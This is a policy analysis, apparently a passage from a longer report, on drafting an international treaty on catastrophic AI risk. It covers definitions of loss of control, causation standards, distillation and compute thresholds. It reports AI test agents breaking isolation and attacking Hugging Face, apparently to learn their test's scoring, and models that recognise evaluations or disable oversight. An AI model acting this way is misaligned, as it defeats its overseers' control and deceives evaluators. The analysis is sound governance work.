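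| Wording | Status | Whose control? | Must control be hard to regain? | Covers a chatbot that ignores an instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Scientific review | Anyone's | Yes | No |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary, under a binding law | Humans' | No | Arguably |
| SB 53 | Law in force | The developer's or user's | No, but the harm must be large | No |
| US Senate bill | Bill | The designers' or operators' | No | Yes |
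| IDAIS, Shanghai | Scientists' statement | Anyone's | Not stated | No |

### A clause and its six elements

A usable clause has to settle whose control matters, what they control, how long they must have lost it, whether they can recover it, how much effect the system has outside its developer's premises, and whether intent matters. One draft might read:

> "Loss of control" means an event in which an AI system acts outside the instructions of the people responsible for it, they do not stop it within 24 hours of the first such act, and it has a significant effect outside their organisation. The intention of any person or system is irrelevant.

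The table changes one element at a time.

| Element | In the draft | Possible change | What the change would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose control | The people responsible for the system | Anyone's | Exclude a stolen model, since the thief controls it |
| Over what | The system's actions | Also the ability to modify it or shut it down | Possibly include every published model, since its developer can't recall the copies |
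| How long | 24 hours from the first act | 24 hours from when the developer notices | Give more time to developers that monitor badly |
| Recovery | No requirement | Regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible | Exclude most incidents that could serve as a warning |
| Outside effect | Significant | None needed | Include an agent that deletes files on its developer's own test computer |
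| Intent | Irrelevant | The system must have tried to escape | Exclude accidents, and require proof of what the system was trying to do |

The draft says "do not stop" because "cannot stop" would lead to disputes over whether the developer could have stopped the system with more effort. Whether and when someone stopped a system is a matter of record. The drawback is that the clause also covers a developer who could have stopped the system and chose not to, though that seems acceptable if other people suffered the effects.

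The time limit is the weakest part. The draft would not cover an agent that emptied 10,000 bank accounts in 20 minutes and then shut itself down. Drafters could shorten the limit to an hour, but some harm would always happen faster. A better approach would be to drop the time limit whenever the outside effect passes a second, higher threshold, such as a number of people left without electricity or money.

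It can also be hard to tell when people have regained control. Gruetzemacher warns that a system under containment might have left dormant copies on other computers, ready to restart when the emergency measures end. A developer could honestly report that it had stopped the system when it had stopped only the copies it knew about. The clause should therefore apply to "the system and every copy of it" and include a duty to keep looking for copies for some months afterwards.

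A clause that doesn't require intent covers considerably more cases. Gruetzemacher separates adversarial loss of control, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it, from accidental loss of control. Accidental loss could happen if many AI agents competed for electricity or money so fast that the people overseeing them couldn't step in, even if no agent was trying to escape. The response should be automatic cut-offs for accidents and planned escalation against an adversary, but a government receiving a warning needs to know about both.

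### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best real case for testing these wordings is the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026 by AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

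METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The incident was arguably a loss of control, a security failure and a case of negligence. OpenAI's agents did something that their test presumably didn't call for, and both the barriers around them and Hugging Face's defences failed. Whether OpenAI was negligent depends on what a reasonable developer would have done in its place, and there is no settled standard for testing such agents.

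The label would matter in a treaty because it decides which rules apply. A government whose company had made the agents might prefer "security failure", which points towards ordinary police work. The victim's government might prefer "loss of control", which would bring in the treaty's inspectors. Experts already disagree over such labels. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argue that policymakers should consider loss of control as well as misuse when they assess a model known for its hacking skills.

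| Wording | Does it cover the break-in? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Probably not | OpenAI could still act to contain the agents |
| EU code of practice | Yes | OpenAI could not reliably direct them |
| SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk | No | The harm was far below the threshold |
| US Senate bill | Yes | The agents went beyond their intended scope |
| Stix and colleagues | Only as Deviation, the lowest degree | Nobody has reported damage near $1.4 billion |
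| The draft clause | Yes, if the effect was "significant" | The attack lasted more than 24 hours and hit another company |

The result depends heavily on when the 24 hours start. If they start at the first unauthorised act, OpenAI missed the deadline. If they start on 20 July, when OpenAI identified its agents, the attack had already been over for a week. Under that second rule, a company that never identified its agents would never miss the deadline.

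The definition in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) has a similar problem. It requires that a human operator "can no longer prevent or constrain undesired outcomes", but OpenAI might well have been able to constrain the agents on 11 July had it known what they were doing. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, which can break at any stage. OpenAI seems to have failed mostly at sensing, so a definition that considers only the ability to intervene could miss this failure.

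### A duty to be able to stop

All these definitions describe a result. Lawyers distinguish an obligation of result, which requires or forbids an outcome, from an obligation of conduct, which requires people to act in a certain way. Drafters could avoid deciding when control has gone by writing the second kind:

> Each party shall ensure that anyone who trains, tests or deploys a covered AI system can see what it is doing and can stop every copy of it within one hour.

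The word "covered" would still need a definition, perhaps a compute threshold. But inspectors would ask whether OpenAI could see what its agents were doing between 11 and 13 July, and would no longer have to decide whether control had been lost at Hugging Face or whether the agents intended anything. OpenAI took until 20 July to connect its agents with the attack, which is strong evidence that it couldn't see what they were doing.

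The words "trains" and "tests" are important because they extend the rule to systems that have not been deployed. In November 2025 OpenAI wrote that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to "robustly align and control them" (Das, 2025, *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI*). A treaty rule with that wording would not have applied to the July break-in, even if the agents had been superintelligent, because OpenAI was still testing them.

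The AI companies' latest proposals also mostly concern conduct. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent fully automated self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. A regulator could check any of these without first defining loss of control. OpenAI's proposed monitoring test for its first capability threshold is also a rule of conduct. The company justifies the test on the grounds that models have become harder to monitor as they have improved.

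A duty of conduct is easier to verify mainly because inspectors can check it before anything goes wrong. Stix and colleagues recommend giving each system only the access and permissions its task needs, and an inspector could compare a written list of these with the system's actual settings. Inspectors could also order a shutdown drill and time it.

Monitoring is harder to test than shutdown, but inspectors could stage harmless unauthorised acts and count how many the developer's monitors noticed. A weak monitor could pass a short test. One that misses one act in ten would still catch all of 20 staged acts about one time in eight, assuming the trials are independent. With 50 staged acts, it would catch them all only about one time in 200.

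A drill mostly shows that staff can stop a system that isn't resisting. The International AI Safety Report says that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, and that in laboratory experiments some have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms. A model that recognised a drill might cooperate only until it ended. Inspectors could reduce this risk by staging drills at random during normal work, though a capable enough model might still recognise them.

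People can also see what a system does without understanding it. OpenAI accepts that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it far exceeded human understanding. A developer could comply with the rule by keeping a complete record of such a system's actions, even if nobody on its staff could judge whether those actions were safe.

The requirement to stop "every copy" would in effect ban publication of any covered model, because nobody can recall a model once it is published. Some governments may want this, but it would be a major concession for those whose leading companies publish their models. Limiting the duty to copies under the developer's control would exempt the copies that are hardest to stop.

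A duty of conduct also doesn't require a warning when a careful developer's AI causes harm. If a company passed every inspection and its agents still broke into a hospital's computers, the company might not have breached the clause, and nothing in the clause would oblige its government to warn anyone. The duty to notify therefore needs a definition of the result, even if the duty to prevent doesn't.

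The clause's largest omission is slow loss of control. Suppose 40 companies supply the AI systems that schedule a country's trains, power stations and food deliveries. Each company can see what its own system does and switch it off within an hour. But after ten years the staff who could do the work by hand have retired, and switching off the systems would leave cities without food, so no government dares to order it. Every company would still be complying with the clause, and an inspector would find nothing wrong at any of them.

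## When a harm counts as caused by AI

If switching off those systems left the cities without food, a court would struggle to decide whether the AI, the retirements or the government had caused the shortage. Deliberate attacks raise the same difficulty in a simpler form. Suppose a man grows a pathogen and releases it in a railway station, killing 60 people. Investigators find that he studied a textbook, worked at night in a university laboratory and asked a chatbot hundreds of questions. A treaty on catastrophic AI risk needs a rule for whether this counts as an AI catastrophe or as a crime by someone who happened to use AI.

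### Four standards

Drafters could choose among four standards, listed here from the loosest to the strictest.

- Involvement: an AI system played some part in the harm.
- Material contribution: the system's part was significant, even if other things helped too.
- But-for causation: the harm would not have happened without the system.
- Marginal uplift: the system made success more likely than a stated baseline of other tools would have.

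The results depend on what the AI did.

| What the AI did | Involvement | Material contribution | But-for causation | Marginal uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated the man's emails to his landlord | Yes | No | No | No |
| Explained a step that his textbook also explains | Yes | Doubtful | No | Little or none |
| Solved a problem that had stopped him for months | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes |
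| Solved that problem after a rival company's chatbot had given him the same answer | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the baseline leaves out the rival |
| Carried out an attack itself, without anyone asking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody to uplift |

A test based on AI involvement is easy to apply using chat records, but it would soon cover most crimes, since criminals use chatbots for the same routine tasks as everyone else. A but-for test excludes those cases by counting a harm only if it would not have happened without the AI. However, if two companies were careless and either one's chatbot would have been enough to cause the harm, both could escape responsibility by arguing that it would have happened anyway because of the other's chatbot.

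Marginal uplift compares the chances of success with and without AI across many attempts, so testers can estimate it before any attack, but it can't show whether AI caused the harm in a particular case. It also doesn't cover loss of control. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't helping a person do anything, so there was no uplift to measure.

As with harm thresholds, a treaty could use a loose standard, such as involvement, for a duty to warn other governments, and a stricter one for a duty to pay compensation.

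California's SB 53 uses material contribution as its test, but doesn't specify how much help is material. Its exclusion for public information is more precise. According to the text in AGORA, the exclusion applies only if the information is available in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", so a company can't claim it by showing that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer.

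The exclusion would probably protect the company whose chatbot repeated the textbook, but probably not the one whose chatbot solved the man's particular problem, because no book contains that advice in a similar form. The exclusion is harder to apply to an answer that somebody has copied from a chatbot onto a public forum. The forum is arguably a source other than a foundation model, so the exclusion could cover more answers as people post more AI output online.

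### What the experiments found

Marginal uplift is the only one of these standards that researchers can test by experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports what it describes as the largest public trial of its kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use the internet either with AI (77 people) or without it (76 people).

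For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance in a Massachusetts laboratory. Using harmless substitutes, they attempted five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with their safety classifiers switched off. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

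The AI group did better in other ways. In cell culture (keeping living cells growing), 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of the AI group.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model added after the main analysis. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success in a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data therefore fit anything from a moderate drop in that chance to more than a doubling.

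The trial was too small to reliably detect an effect at the completion rates it found. The team had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard calculation, a good chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 7%, a 1.4-fold uplift, would take about 1,700 people in each group. An inspectorate could hardly run a trial of that size for every new model, given that two came out during the eight weeks of this one.

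Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. Their participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single model. A more practised user might get much more help from the same systems.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different figure for work done entirely on computers. In the study, 57 novices worked on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests for which experts' scores were available, novices with AI beat experts who had only the internet. The models often did better alone than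 with a novice using them.

Both studies used models from 2025, many of them the same. If a treaty applied to models that at least double a novice's chance of success, it would exclude these models based on the laboratory estimate but cover them based on the computer study. The technical annex would therefore have to specify the task as well as the threshold. Laboratory work is closer to what an attacker has to do, though the trial made it easier by supplying the equipment and materials.

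The choice of participants matters too. Neither study recruited anyone like the "well-resourced threat actors" that Anthropic worried about with Mythos 5. A hacking trial would need only computers, so it could be larger and quicker. But if a model can find and exploit a flaw by itself, comparing novices with and without the model would understate what it can do.

### A ratio or a difference

Even if drafters could measure uplift perfectly, they would have to decide how to express it. The treaty could cover a model that at least doubles an attacker's chance of success (a ratio test) or one that raises that chance by at least 1 percentage point (an absolute test). The table illustrates both tests with invented chances.

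| Attacker | Chance without AI | Chance with AI | Ratio test | Absolute test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone novice, 1.4-fold uplift | 1 in 1,000 | 1.4 in 1,000 | Not covered | Not covered: adds 4 in 10,000 |
| Trained group, 1.4-fold uplift | 10 in 100 | 14 in 100 | Not covered | Covered: adds 4 in 100 |
| Lone novice, fourfold uplift | 1 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 | Covered | Not covered: adds 3 in 10,000 |

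The same 1.4-fold uplift adds a hundred times as much danger for the trained group as for the novice. The ratio test covers neither case, but it does cover the model that adds the least danger.

The absolute test is closer to what governments care about, how many more attacks will succeed, but that also depends on how many people try. If AI raises the chance of success by 4 in 10,000 for each of 1,000 novices, the expected number of successful attacks rises by 0.4. The increase is the same if AI raises the chance by 4 in 100 for each of ten trained groups. Governments would have to guess at the number of attackers, and at their chances without AI, which no trial with volunteers can measure. A ratio is easier to estimate, so a practical treaty might set a ratio for each kind of attacker, with a lower one for trained groups.

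Developers rely on the word "significant", but it doesn't settle when a harm counts as caused by AI. *Silent Revision* (2026), which tracks changes in developers' safety frameworks, describes one framework that ruled out releasing a model that gave "significant uplift towards realization of a catastrophic outcome". A later version allows deployment if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate.

### The moving baseline

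Every uplift figure also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. Hong and colleagues compared AI with internet access that excluded AI. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes comparing a new open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, with existing tools and companies' proprietary models. If the new model only does what people can already do cheaply elsewhere, its release adds very little risk. This reasoning is sensible for a single release, since blocking a model achieves little if attackers already have an equivalent. According to the framework, most evaluations still don't make such comparisons systematically.

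The argument causes trouble when regulators apply it to one release after another. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily let the overall risk grow exponentially. Suppose a treaty covers any model that raises an attacker's chance of success to at least 1.5 times what it was with the previous release, and each new model raises it to 1.2 times. The treaty would never cover any model, yet after ten releases the attacker's chance of success would be 1.2^10, or about 6.2, times what it was at the start. If the treaty compared each model with the starting point instead, it would cover the third, which brings the chance to about 1.7 times its original level.

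A hosted model is also a poor baseline for an open-weight one, because attackers would still have the open-weight model if the company shut the hosted one down.

Drafters could repair the test by fixing the baseline in the technical annex:

> "Uplift" means the increase in a person's chance of success compared with the tools publicly available on 1 January 2022.

That date is before ChatGPT, so every later model's uplift would count in full, whatever its rivals had already released.

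However, a fixed baseline becomes harder to reproduce over time. Testers can't rebuild the internet of 2022, and each year search engines use more AI and ordinary websites contain more AI writing. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the devices and the network, but four of the 76 people in their internet group still reported using them occasionally. By 2035, testers might struggle to find volunteers who had ever researched anything without AI. Volunteers without that experience would probably do worse on the internet alone than people did in 2022, which would make every model look more dangerous than it was.

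The threshold would also stop distinguishing between models. Once small, free models had all exceeded it, the treaty would cover every model in common use, and blocking one more would not prevent any harm.

SB 53's exclusion avoids the need for a baseline date by leaving foundation models out of the comparison. Its baseline can include better textbooks and websites as they appear, but not other developers' chatbots. Testers would still have to keep the comparison group from using AI, and AI text on public websites would still make it harder to separate the baseline from AI's contribution.

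A treaty could use two baselines for different decisions. A model's uplift over tools without AI would determine whether the treaty covered it, and so whether its developer had to test and guard it. Its uplift over models that attackers can already download would determine whether blocking its release was worthwhile. The treaty would then account for the total uplift from AI without requiring governments to ban models that offer attackers nothing new.

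### What one state would have to prove against another

Suppose the man in the railway station used a chatbot from another country, and the victims' government demands compensation from that country for failing to regulate the company. International law already has a test of causation for such claims. In its judgment on the Bosnian genocide, the International Court of Justice (2007) looked for a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between Serbia's failure to act and the 1995 massacres at Srebrenica. It found that Serbia had broken its duty to prevent genocide, but awarded no compensation because nobody had shown that the means Serbia had would have been enough to stop the killing. The Court in effect applied but-for causation, with a demanding standard of proof.

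The uplift figures suggest that test would be hard to meet. If 100 trained groups attempted an attack, 10 would succeed without AI and 14 with a 1.4-fold uplift. Assuming that AI never holds anyone back, it made the difference in 4 of the 14 successes, or 29%. In any one successful attack, AI therefore probably did not make the difference. It becomes more likely than not to have done so only when uplift exceeds twofold, and even the 4.16-fold uplift from the computer study gives a probability of only 76%. The victims' government would also have to show that regulation would have kept the man from using some other model.

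The Court kept the same test in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. According to the American Society of International Law, the Court accepted that the causal link is "more tenuous" for climate harm than for local pollution, but said that courts could still establish it case by case. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that a state doesn't escape responsibility just because other causes contributed to the same damage. So the textbook and the university laboratory would not by themselves excuse the chatbot's home state, but they would make it harder to show that the attack would otherwise have failed.

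A duty of due diligence avoids much of this, because causation matters for compensation but not for whether a state breached the duty. Under the 2007 judgment, a state must use all means reasonably available to it, and proving that they wouldn't have worked is no defense. The duty starts when the state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk. How much a state must do depends on its capacity to influence the people concerned, so an AI version would require far more of the United States or China than of Barbados. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the climate opinion means that a state may be responsible if it fails to regulate private emitters. Governments could argue the same about AI developers.

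The International Court of Justice held that a state breaches a duty to prevent an event only if the event happens, though it confined its account of the duty to the Genocide Convention. This gap in due diligence matters more for AI than for most subjects. Under that rule, if a treaty obliged states to "prevent AI catastrophes", a government that let a company release a dangerous model without any checks would not be in breach until people died. It could then argue that the deaths weren't an AI catastrophe, and the dispute would again depend on the four standards.

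Drafters can avoid that by making each precaution a duty in its own right:

> Each party shall ensure that nobody releases a covered model before an approved body has measured its uplift.

A government would breach this clause on the day of an untested release, whether or not anyone ever misused the model.

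## Fine-tuned, distilled and merged models

A duty to test every covered model before release works only if governments agree on what counts as a new model. Developers often build new models from existing ones, which takes far less computation than training from scratch. A compute threshold can therefore cover the original model but miss a derivative that is nearly as capable.

### Three ways to reuse a model

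Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, for example on legal documents so that it gives lawyers better answers. The new model starts with all of the original's parameters, and so with most of its abilities. The extra training is usually small. In 2025 few modifications used a third as much computation as the original model's training, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025).

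Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a more capable one, the teacher. The student's developer needs the teacher's outputs but not its parameters, as Financial Express' *What is AI distillation* explains. Companies routinely use distillation to make cheaper versions of their own models.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which allows a rough estimate of the computation that distillation requires. By the Commission's rule of thumb, training an ordinary language model takes 6 × parameters × tokens of training text, in FLOP. If each exchange ran to 2,000 tokens, a student with 100 billion parameters would need about 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP to train on all of them once. The student also needs pre-training first, which takes much more computation,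 but its developer can start from a model that somebody else has published.

Merging combines the parameters of several models with the same structure, for example by averaging them number by number. Averaging two models with a trillion parameters each takes about two trillion operations, which one H100 can do in less than a second.

### The European one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on a model's provider, the company that develops it and puts it on the European market. The Act doesn't specify when a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of a new one. The Commission explains this in guidelines, which aren't binding but which it will follow when it enforces the Act. Under the guidelines, a firm becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model. The usual sign of a significant change is that the modification used more than a third of the original's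 training compute.

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and another firm fine-tunes it with 5 × 10^24 FLOP. The second firm isn't a provider, because it used less than 10^25 FLOP, a third of the original amount. Yet it used about as much as Scher and colleagues list for the whole of gpt-oss-120B, a model that OpenAI published in 2025.

The answer changes if the firm doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it. The firm must then use a third of the Act's 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24, as the cutoff. The same fine-tune now exceeds it, so whether the firm takes on the systemic-risk duties depends on whether the original model's developer has disclosed its training compute.

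The Commission's consultation draft set a much lower, fixed threshold of about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. This fine-tune used more than 1,600 times that much. The final rule is relative because training a larger model on the same new data takes more computation, and the Commission didn't want to discourage people from modifying small models.

The result is reasonable for European purposes. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those who modify a model become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", and even then they need to document only their own changes. The original company still has to assess its model's risks.

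The rule is poorly suited to a treaty against catastrophe, which has a different aim. A firm can make a model much more dangerous with very little computation, for instance by training away its refusals to help with weapons. Small modifications also add up. If five firms in turn each added 30% of the original model's training compute, the last model would have had 2.5 times the original's compute, and none of the firms would have crossed the threshold.

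How a distilled model is regulated depends on who distils it. If a company distils its own model, the European Commission appears to treat the result as part of the same model, so the company's duties continue. If a rival does it, the result is a new model, and the teacher's training compute doesn't count towards the systemic-risk threshold. The rival must count the compute used to generate the training text, unless the text is public, but it can hardly know how much the teacher's owner used to answer each question. A student trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP would reach a twentieth of the threshold.

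### The cap in the MIRI draft

The draft by Scher and colleagues caps post-training at 10^23 FLOP, whatever the size of the original model. The cap includes any further training of models older than the treaty. The 5 × 10^24 fine-tune is 50 times the cap, even if the firm only wants to improve the model's tax advice. The treaty's technical body could grant exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

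The cap works better against one large modification than against many small ones, because it applies to each run separately and neither the definitions nor the article on training requires inspectors to add runs together. Ten runs of 9 × 10^22 would total 9 × 10^23. Inspectors could refuse the later ones, because every run above 10^22 needs their written approval, but nobody has to report smaller runs. Drafters could instead cap the total training a model has received since the treaty took effect.

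A distilled model might avoid the post-training cap altogether. If the student starts from random parameters, its training counts as pre-training, which has a limit of 10^24, so inspectors could approve a run of 5 × 10^23. If it starts from an existing model, the same run counts as post-training and is five times the cap.

Inspectors could also stop distillation because runs above 10^22 may use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could leave distillation off the list, though that would also stop companies from making cheap versions of their own models.

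The draft mostly doesn't cover merging. It defines a training run as a process that optimises parameters through learning or search, and simply averaging models' parameters involves neither. But a firm that tried hundreds of combinations and kept the best one would arguably be searching, and so conducting a training run.

### The same four models under three rules

The table compares these two rules with Aguirre's count, which includes the training of a model's ancestors. It assumes that the original is older than the treaty, that different firms made the other three models, and that the merged model averages the original and its fine-tuned version.

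| Model and its own training | European Commission | Scher and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 3 × 10^25 | Systemic-risk duties | Lawful to keep and use | 3 × 10^25 |
| Fine-tuned, 5 × 10^24 | No new duties if the firm knows the original's compute, systemic-risk duties if it can't | Banned | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| Distilled, 5 × 10^23 | Ordinary duties only | Allowed with approval if trained from scratch, otherwise banned | Just over 3 × 10^25 |
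| Merged, almost none | Unclear | Not covered | 3.5 × 10^25 |

The Commission's guidelines leave the merged model's status in Europe unclear. The Commission counts the parents' training towards the model's total training compute, which puts it far above 10^25. But the firm that merged the parents has duties only if its modification passed the one-third threshold, and the Commission doesn't explain whether the second parent's training counts as part of the modification.

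Under Aguirre's count, all four models are above 10^25, where he wants regulation to start, and far below 10^27, where he wants a ban. This is the only one of the three rules that treats the four models alike, which seems right if their abilities are similar.

A rule that adds up the training compute of a merged model's parents must also specify how to count a shared ancestor. Suppose a firm merges two lightly fine-tuned versions of one model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations. The total is about 6 × 10^25 if the ancestor counts once and 1.2 × 10^26 if it counts twice. Only the second total exceeds the 10^26 threshold in California's law.

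### How much ability carries over

Whether a distilled model's training compute should include its teacher's depends on how much ability the model gains from distillation. American companies have complained about distillation for nearly two years, but most of their public evidence concerns the scale of the copying rather than the ability gained.

OpenAI complained about DeepSeek in January 2025, according to Kobie's *What is AI distillation* (2026). In February 2026 it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got round its access restrictions to harvest outputs, Just Security reports. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax the same month. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). OpenAI accused Moonshot on 30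 September, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. China's government calls the accusations unfounded and, according to Kobie, replied that Americans had extensively distilled Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites one such case, a South China Morning Post claim that the American company Thinking Machines used a Moonshot model to generate early training data.

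The agencies say that distillation gives Chinese companies "significantly shorter" development times and lower costs. Tom's Hardware reports speculation that distillation explains how DeepSeek in 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 2026 nearly matched the best American models. Good engineering could also explain much of this progress, and similar answers from two models don't prove that one was trained on the other's output.

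A fair test would compare two otherwise identical student models, one trained with the teacher model's answers and one without. A treaty body could commission that experiment, but the companies making the accusations can't run it because they don't have their rivals' training data.

The answer matters especially for the MIRI draft. Scher and colleagues used the 3 × 10^24 FLOP spent training DeepSeek-V3 as a reference point for their limit, and the agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled American models to train V3. If the allegation is true, that figure leaves out part of the computation behind V3's abilities. A developer working within the limit might then do worse than expected without a strong teacher and better than expected with one. Strong teachers would still be available, because the draft allows continued use of models that predate the treaty.

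### Counting ancestry

Drafters who want to count ancestors might write:

> A model's training compute includes the training compute of every model whose parameters it contains and every model whose outputs make up more than a tenth of its training data. Each ancestor's compute is counted only once.

The first half should work fairly well. Inspectors can compare two models' parameters directly, and a fine-tuned model's usually stay close to the original's.

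The second half would miss the campaigns that American companies complain about. Sixteen million exchanges of 2,000 tokens come to 32 billion tokens. The European Commission lists several small language models trained on between 3.3 and 36 trillion tokens. The exchanges would make up about 1% of the smallest of those data sets and 0.1% of the largest. If drafters lowered the share to 0.1%, they would probably cover every developer who collects text from the web, because so much web text now comes from chatbots.

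A treaty could instead count outputs that a developer deliberately collected from another model. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors could see all the data for any run above 10^22 FLOP, so they might notice millions of conversations in the same format. But a developer who had bought the conversations from a third party might not know which model wrote them.

Any ancestry rule would also need a minimum size for distilled models. Otherwise a spellchecker trained on a chatbot's sentences would inherit the chatbot's 3 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute and need the same licence.

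### Testing the result

Testing what a derivative model can do avoids the need to trace its history. The European Commission can similarly designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. But the Commission treats "most advanced" as a standard that changes over time. A distilled model that equals last year's best may therefore fall outside the class this year, though it would be just as useful to a poisoner. A treaty would do better to set a fixed level of capability.

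Under the MIRI draft, the technical body could ask for copies of any model trained with more than 10^22 FLOP and pause the training if it saw worrying abilities. This would cover many distilled models but no merged ones, because nobody would have to report merged models.

Another option is to test a derivative model against its parent. If the treaty covered the parent and the derivative scored within an agreed margin of it, the same duties would apply to both, and governments wouldn't have to decide how much ability is too much. The test would work only if the parent's owner cooperated and the derivative's developer didn't submit a weakened copy. Developers also publish so many fine-tuned models that a treaty body could test only a sample.

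### Guarding the outputs

Companies could make their models harder to distil, and some already do. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that, on early evidence, Anthropic's new safeguards cut distillers' data harvest by about 90% to 99%. That would still leave between 160,000 and 1.6 million of the original 16 million exchanges, and it isn't clear how many it takes to train a student model.

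Safeguards at one company may also just send distillers to another. Sources cited in the same article said that Anthropic's restrictions pushed the Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI. According to Tom's Hardware, distillers have also bought logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. Checks on new accounts would not stop this.

A treaty could require every company to guard its models' outputs, but inspectors would have trouble checking compliance. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that monitoring every copy of a running model requires knowing where all the copies are. They suggest keeping the parameters inside a closely watched data centre. Open-weight models, which include many of China's flagship models, cannot be confined this way, and anyone can use them as teachers.

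A duty to guard outputs would also be politically awkward, because it would protect American companies' business as well as public safety. OpenAI's terms, for example, generally forbid customers to use its outputs to develop competing models. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses the accusations to contain its AI industry, and would probably want something in return for signing such a clause.

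### Relying on the lead time

Governments could also accept the gap. Student models usually stay somewhat behind their teachers, so if a treaty stopped the training of stronger teacher models, the best models would improve slowly even as their abilities spread to smaller ones. Accepting the gap may be tolerable for loss of control, but it is much worse for misuse, because a terrorist could run a small distilled model at home.

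If a treaty allowed training to continue, as Aguirre's would up to 10^27 FLOP, distillation would determine how long governments had before a new ability spread. That time could be short. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, AFP reported, and by late October anonymous sources were claiming that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on its outputs to train their latest models. Nobody has published evidence for the claim, and even if true, it wouldn't show that those models match Astra. Two months would give companies time to fix some of the software flaws that a model like Astra can find, but would not be long enough to develop and distribute a vaccine.

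## Updating the technical annex without a new ratification

Distillation and better training methods let developers train more capable models without crossing a fixed compute threshold. The parties need a way to change the threshold, and the ordinary process of amendment and ratification is slow.

By default, under article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment binds only the states that accept it. A treaty can set its own rule, and Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention makes the main text hard to amend. A third of the parties must support considering the proposal before a conference is called. The conference must then adopt it by a majority of all parties, with nobody voting against, and the amendment takes effect only once every state that voted for it has ratified it. With 193 parties, that means 65 states to call the conference, at least 97 votes in favour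 and at least 97 ratifications.

Governments have reasons to like the slowness of ratification. A parliament that ratifies a limit of 10^24 FLOP knows roughly which of its companies the limit will hurt. If officials abroad can later cut the limit tenfold, the parliament has agreed to harm it couldn't foresee. A rival government might also use that power to hold back the country's industry. Treaties therefore often require full consent for changes to the main text and allow a quicker procedure for annexes.

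### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

The parties to the *Montreal Protocol* can speed up cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals through "adjustments", under Article 2(9).

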